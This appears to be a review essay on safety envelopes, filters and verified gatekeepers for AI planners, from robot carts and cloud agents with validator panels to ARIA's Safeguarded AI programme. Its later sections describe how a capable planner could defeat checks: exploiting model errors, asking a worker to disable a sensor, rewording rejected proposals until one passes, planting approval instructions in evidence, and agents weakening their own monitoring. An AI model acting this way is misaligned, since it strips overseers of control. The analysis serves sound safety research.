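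| Disturbance | Slopes, bumps, pushes | Customers, other operators, attackers | Everything else that influences the person |
| Harm | Collision | Data loss, exposure, outage | Injury, financial ruin, distress |
| Fallback | Stand still | Refuse or undo | Refuse or refer to someone else |

The robot has all six, provided that harm means collision. The language model sets the destinations, and ordinary software caps the speed of the planning point, checks the path against enlarged obstacles and holds the point still when a proposal fails. The tracking error bound applies to the language model as it would to any other planner. But the language model also determines what the robot carries and to whom. The proof covers only the robot's motion, so the robot could bring bleach to a child who asked for juice and stay within its bound all the way.

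*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a cloud agent that has to free up disk space. It finds a backup folder called "active", takes the name to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the contents, which are the database's only usable restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it.

The cloud provider's records describe the configuration exactly, whereas a robot's sensors give only an approximate description of a room. But a check could have protected the last usable backups only if someone had recorded which files they were. With that record, a simple rule against deleting the last complete backup would have stopped the command, without any understanding of language.

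Limits on the cloud agent's commands are easy to set. In He and Yu's design, agents fill in a form, called an execution contract, instead of getting an open terminal. The form lists the resources to change, the operations to perform and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. Disturbances are harder to limit, because nothing restricts attackers or a sudden rush of customers the way physics restricts the wind. Engineers can sometimes create a limit, for instance by making the network drop requests above a fixed rate, and a proof can then rely on it.

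Refusing the agent's proposals is not always a safe fallback. Suppose a disk has $F$ gigabytes free and fills at no more than $r$ gigabytes per hour, and an engineer needs up to $T$ hours to respond to a call and make space. The situation is recoverable as long as

$$h = F - rT \ge 0.$$

This corresponds to the cart's braking distance. With $r=5$ and $T=2$, the check must call the engineer before free space drops below 10 gigabytes. Below that level, the disk can fill up and stop the database even if the check rejects every proposal. Undoing a change is a better fallback where it works, but nobody can restore deleted data without a backup or recall data that has left the company.

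Every part of the design is hard to apply to an AI assistant. The safety check has access only to the text of the conversation, so it cannot distinguish a locksmith from a burglar who asks the same question about opening a certain lock. No equation predicts how a person will react to an answer. Limiting an answer's length does not prevent harm, since "yes" is a dangerous answer to someone who asks whether bleach and ammonia are safe to mix.

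### A safety filter for conversations

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, argue that control theory can still help, because harm in a conversation may develop over several turns. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl is harmless in itself, but the child may choose a metal one and later put it in the microwave. A filter that looks ahead would specify a microwave-safe bowl. Today's main approach, training a model's outputs to match human examples and feedback, does not analyse such sequences.

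Bajcsy and Fisac replace the physical state with $z$, the internal representation that the AI keeps of the interaction so far. A function $\ell(z)$ measures how far this state is from failure, and the value function is

$$V(z_0)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\sigma}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(z_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the AI's strategy and $\sigma$ is the person's behaviour, which has to stay within a stated bound. This is the worst-case clearance of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, with a person in place of the wind. The filter has the usual monitor, fallback policy and rule for intervening, and the theorem resembles the Simplex proofs. If the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback policy can still keep the conversation safe, the filtered conversation never enters a failure state, whatever the AI proposes and however the person behaves within the bound.

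The value of this guarantee depends heavily on the bound placed on people's behaviour. If people may do anything, someone could come to harm after any reply, so $V$ is negative everywhere and the filter cannot approve anything. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore let designers exclude reckless behaviour, such as taking a harmful action while aware of its consequences. But a warning makes the person aware of the consequences, so the filter no longer has to account for the dangerous action. It could then approve almost any answer with enough warnings attached, even though people do ignore warnings, as F-16 pilots did.

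The guarantee also covers only failures that the AI can infer. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that a chatbot may not readily detect the psychological effect of a racist remark on the reader. In addition, $z$ comes from the AI's own encoder, the part of the network that turns the conversation into numbers. Engineers can replace the part that chooses the words without affecting the theorem, but a new encoder changes what the numbers mean, so they would have to rebuild the monitor. In a robot, by contrast, retraining the planner leaves the position sensor unchanged.

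The equation for computing $V$ has a smaller gap, because it averages over what the AI might observe next. Suppose a reply leads to a state with value 1 nine times in ten, and otherwise to a state with value −5. The average is

$$0.9\times 1-0.1\times 5=0.4,$$

so a monitor based on this equation approves the reply, although one time in ten it leads to a state from which the AI cannot guarantee safety. Using the worst observation instead of the average would close the gap but make the filter stricter.

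Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and they report no experiment with the filter. But they showed GPT-4 a conversation about microwave popcorn and asked whether the user might have come to harm. Its answer included the danger of an unsuitable bowl, which they present as anecdotal evidence. They hope that better AI models will also predict people better, so that the assurances improve along with the systems.

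### Guaranteed safe AI and the complexity of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of designs with three components. A *world model* predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The AI may remain a black box. FaSTrack is a narrow example in which the tracking model is part of the world model and the specification is the absence of collisions.

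Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence. Testers may miss a rare failure, and a system may behave differently when it detects a test. They compare the problem with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. However, bridge engineers could measure the loads and the strength of their materials.

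Some proposed applications are similarly well defined, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Forbidding a chatbot from giving harmful advice is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the specification would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts. Forbidding advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would instead require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

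Sceptics can reply that the approach fails in the open-ended settings where people most want a guarantee. A proof applies to a model of the world but cannot show that the model is accurate. Engineers can check a cart's model by measurement because they know which quantities matter. Nobody has a complete list of those quantities for a conversation or a household, and every detail added to the model makes verification harder. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, favour a layered design but concede that the link between observations and the symbols in a world model is often incomplete in open environments, and that perception alone cannot remove the resulting uncertainty.

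Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the verifier can take the model's uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe over $n$ steps stays safe in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

For $\epsilon=0.001$, this is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. The value of $\epsilon$ is hard to justify because engineers would probably estimate it from past operation, and a planner that searches hard for good outcomes may reach unusual states where the model is wrong more often.

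They also argue that an AI able to execute complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This reply is weaker, because a planner's model has to be accurate only along the route it chooses, while a verifier's model has to be accurate along every route the planner might choose.

Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models, because other people can challenge the assumptions, but it doesn't make the resulting guarantee strong. For human behaviour, they suggest specifying a set of possibilities and requiring safety for each. With an assistant, this brings back the problem of choosing the bound, since a wide set rules out nearly every answer and narrowing it leaves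 out some real people.

The sceptics therefore have a strong case against any promise that an assistant will never cause harm, but a much weaker one against a promise that a database will never accept connections from the public internet. This is because engineers can state the database condition exactly and test it on the real network.

### How a capable planner could defeat a fixed margin

A more capable planner does not need a larger margin if the assumptions of the proof hold. The cart's 18-centimetre margin already covers the most harmful sequence of commands within the limits. A more capable planner might find that sequence when a weaker one would not, but the cart would still stay within 18 centimetres of the plan. A margin calibrated on one planner's runs may be too small for a more capable planner.

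A planner's capability matters if it leads people to permit a wider range of commands. Warehouse operators who trust their new planner may raise the cart's speed cap from 0.5 to 0.8 m/s, and the cart then needs a margin of 40.5 centimetres. A company might let a successful cloud agent manage user accounts as well as servers. In both cases, engineers have to compute a new envelope before they grant the new permissions.

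A capable planner may also exploit errors in the model. Suppose one aisle has a worn floor on which the cart can accelerate and brake at only 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, so that it needs a margin of 24 centimetres there. A mediocre planner rarely uses this aisle, but a better one takes it on every run because it is the shortest route. The margin was always 6 centimetres too small in that aisle, but the error now matters every day. A reward for speed is enough to cause this, even without hostile intent. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with definitions of harm. A measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once an AI optimises against it.

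Finally, the planner may act outside the channel that the model describes. If the robot has a loudspeaker, the language model could ask a worker to move a barrier or switch off a sensor, and no margin around obstacles, however large, would prevent that. Wan and colleagues exclude such routes with their no-bypass assumption, but an agent with broad access to computers has many more of them than a cart does. OpenAI's October 2026 account of agents that weakened their own monitoring shows that designers cannot take this assumption for granted. Engineers have to make sure that the account running the agent has no rights over the check.

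### What the filter refuses when harm or the state is unclear

If harm is vaguely defined, a cautious designer may try to satisfy every plausible definition, and the envelope shrinks. Suppose five definitions of harmful advice each reject 10% of harmless answers. A filter that enforces all five still rejects only 10% if they all reject the same answers. If their errors are independent, it rejects

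$$1-0.9^5=41\%.$$

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications together, which could reduce how many tasks the system completes. In Wilkinson and colleagues' robot-arm tests, completion fell from 50% to 39% on the tasks where the filter could mistake the target for an obstacle.

Poor observation also forces refusals, by the limit that Wan and colleagues proved. If locksmiths and burglars send the assistant identical questions, a filter that helps at most 1% of burglars must refuse at least 99% of locksmiths. A follow-up question helps if the two groups tend to answer differently. If it raises $\delta$, the measure of how well the data distinguish them, to 0.6, the minimum refusal rate falls to

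$$1-0.01-0.6=39\%.$$

But burglars can learn to answer like locksmiths, and $\delta$ then falls back towards zero. Checking a trade licence would probably work better, because a licence is harder to fake than an answer.

When refusal is the only certified fallback, the filter may approve a proposal only if refusing everything afterwards would be safe. It would not be safe in the microwave example, because if the assistant tells the child to heat the food in a bowl and then stops answering, the child may use a metal one. The filter must therefore correct or block the advice before the assistant gives it. It would also have to block any task that is dangerous to abandon halfway. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, where nobody can safely switch off the controller while the car is moving, and call for a trustworthy backup system suited to each use.

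A designer can make refusal count as safe by defining harm relative to doing nothing. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, gives an example specification that limits how much the system may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Refusal always meets this specification because it adds no harm. However, the specification also leaves out harm that the AI could have prevented. If the disk fills up while the check rejects every attempt to make space, the resulting outage does not violate the specification.

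Neither Bajcsy and Fisac nor Dalrymple and colleagues tested a filter on a general assistant, so they report no refusal rates. Measurements of how much filters interfere with normal operation come from physical machines and vary widely. The ground-collision system for light aircraft would have intervened unnecessarily in 34% of recorded flights, while the braking filter on a robot arm left task completion almost unchanged.

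### Language-model planners behind checks in 2026

In He and Yu's system, a panel of other language models reviews the changes that cloud agents propose. The validators come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each validator examines the execution contract and the agent's evidence in a sandbox with read-only access, then casts a signed vote. A separate gate carries out the change only if the votes meet a threshold that depends on the risk, and some roles have a veto.

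In tests of a prototype on 500 scenarios modelled on real infrastructure work, a single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, and the panel approved 0.3%. The panel added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk, which is acceptable for a firewall change but would be far too slow for a robot. These safety results exclude ambiguous scenarios, where a vague definition of harm would cause the most trouble.

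The improvement depends on the validators making different mistakes. If two validators each miss a share $p$ of unsafe changes and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both miss a share

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

If two models each err with probability $p=0.185$, the probability that both err is 3.4% when their errors are independent but 11% when the correlation is 0.5. He and Yu therefore estimate the correlations from past decisions and require a mix of models.

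The gate can prove that the right validators voted, but not that they judged correctly, and He and Yu say they do not aim to prove absolute safety. Retries weaken the gate further. If each attempt has an independent 0.3% chance of approval, an agent that rewords an unsafe proposal 100 times has a 26% chance of getting it through. The validators also read material the agent supplies, which He and Yu warn may contain hidden instructions to approve the change. Such instructions would break the no-bypass assumption.

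In the GURU system of Grosvenor and colleagues, language models translate a person's request into a formal language, and smaller learned models propose actions. A rules engine blocks any action that would break a hard limit. The final decision to accept or reject the result then rests on an established physics program or similar validated method. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a second language model is not an independent check, because it often misses the same errors as the first.

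On 100 new aircraft shapes, GURU set up airflow simulations that reached a stable solution in 74% of single attempts, up from less than 1%. Better retrieval of instructions and specialised training raised its success at operating ParaView, a program for displaying simulation results, from 55% to 75%. These figures measure usefulness more than containment, because a failed simulation wastes computing time but does not injure anyone. In a test on predicting collision risks in orbit, a learned model combined with validated orbit calculations scored higher than the four other methods, including fully fine-tuned language models, so the layered design did not reduce accuracy on that task. Grosvenor and colleagues present some applications as less mature than others, and several parts of the proposed reactor control system remain research targets.

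Zheng and colleagues propose a research agenda and report no test results. In their design, language models and similar systems turn sensor data into an explicit list of objects, positions and relations, and help with planning, but never control the machine directly. A Simplex layer supervises the learned controller. If the same model interprets the scene and proposes the plan, one mistake can cause errors in both the plan and the check. Zheng and colleagues want the interpretation to include its uncertainty and be marked "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that the check can switch to the fallback controller.

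### AI-written proofs and the cost of verification

Proofs about computer code used to take years of expert effort, but they now take much less. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs show, for example, that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

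*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the new proofs at 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library. Nobody has to read them all, because a proof checker tests every step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a checker in a few hundred lines of code. This is an example of an unverified AI behind a trusted check. The conditions are unusually favourable because the checker has access to the whole proof, the rules of logic do not change, and rejecting a bad proof does no damage.

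With proofs that take less effort, engineers could verify the code of a safety envelope's monitor, switch and fallback controller, and not only the equations behind them. Such a proof would have exposed the faulty boundary test in FaSTrack's printed algorithm.

Proofs that take less work to produce do not make the model of the world more accurate. A bug-free program can still calculate an 18-centimetre margin for the cart when a heavy load requires a larger one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the match between the verified model and the implemented system as a point for assessors to examine separately from the soundness of the proof. This match can fail even for computers. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers compromised through physical properties of the hardware.

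### Safeguarded AI's turn to cybersecurity

Safeguarded AI, the programme that Ammann now directs, originally set out to test the layered design on capable AI. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it with £59 million. In early 2024, its organisers planned to show that advanced AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. They also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

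The programme changed course in November 2025. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that many of the capabilities it needed would soon arrive without a dedicated team. ARIA moved the £18 million meant for such a team to a toolkit for writing and checking proofs. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

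ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page gives another reason: rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This weakens the original plan because a gatekeeper contains only the systems behind it, and anyone who can run a powerful model on their own computers can do so without one.

ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of projects on physical systems, although the first-phase projects will run to their scheduled end. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists theoretical projects, some closed and some active, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents. None of this groundwork measures how well a gatekeeper contains a capable AI. ARIA's reasons for the cancellation concerned the pace of AI progress and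 the prospects for agreement, so it is not evidence that the mathematics fails, but it leaves the original idea without its planned large-scale test.

The programme, which ends in 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The ingredients of a proof are easier to supply in cybersecurity because designers determine a program's possible states, the effects of its commands and the inputs it accepts. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

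The 2026 call for projects also had a track for adversarial evaluation, according to ARIA. Attack teams can look for weaknesses that a proof's assumptions leave out. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, people will need to review the assumptions and specifications most carefully. For He and Yu's cloud agent, a proof could show that no command reaches the database without passing the gate, but someone would still have to record that the folder named "active" contains the last backups.
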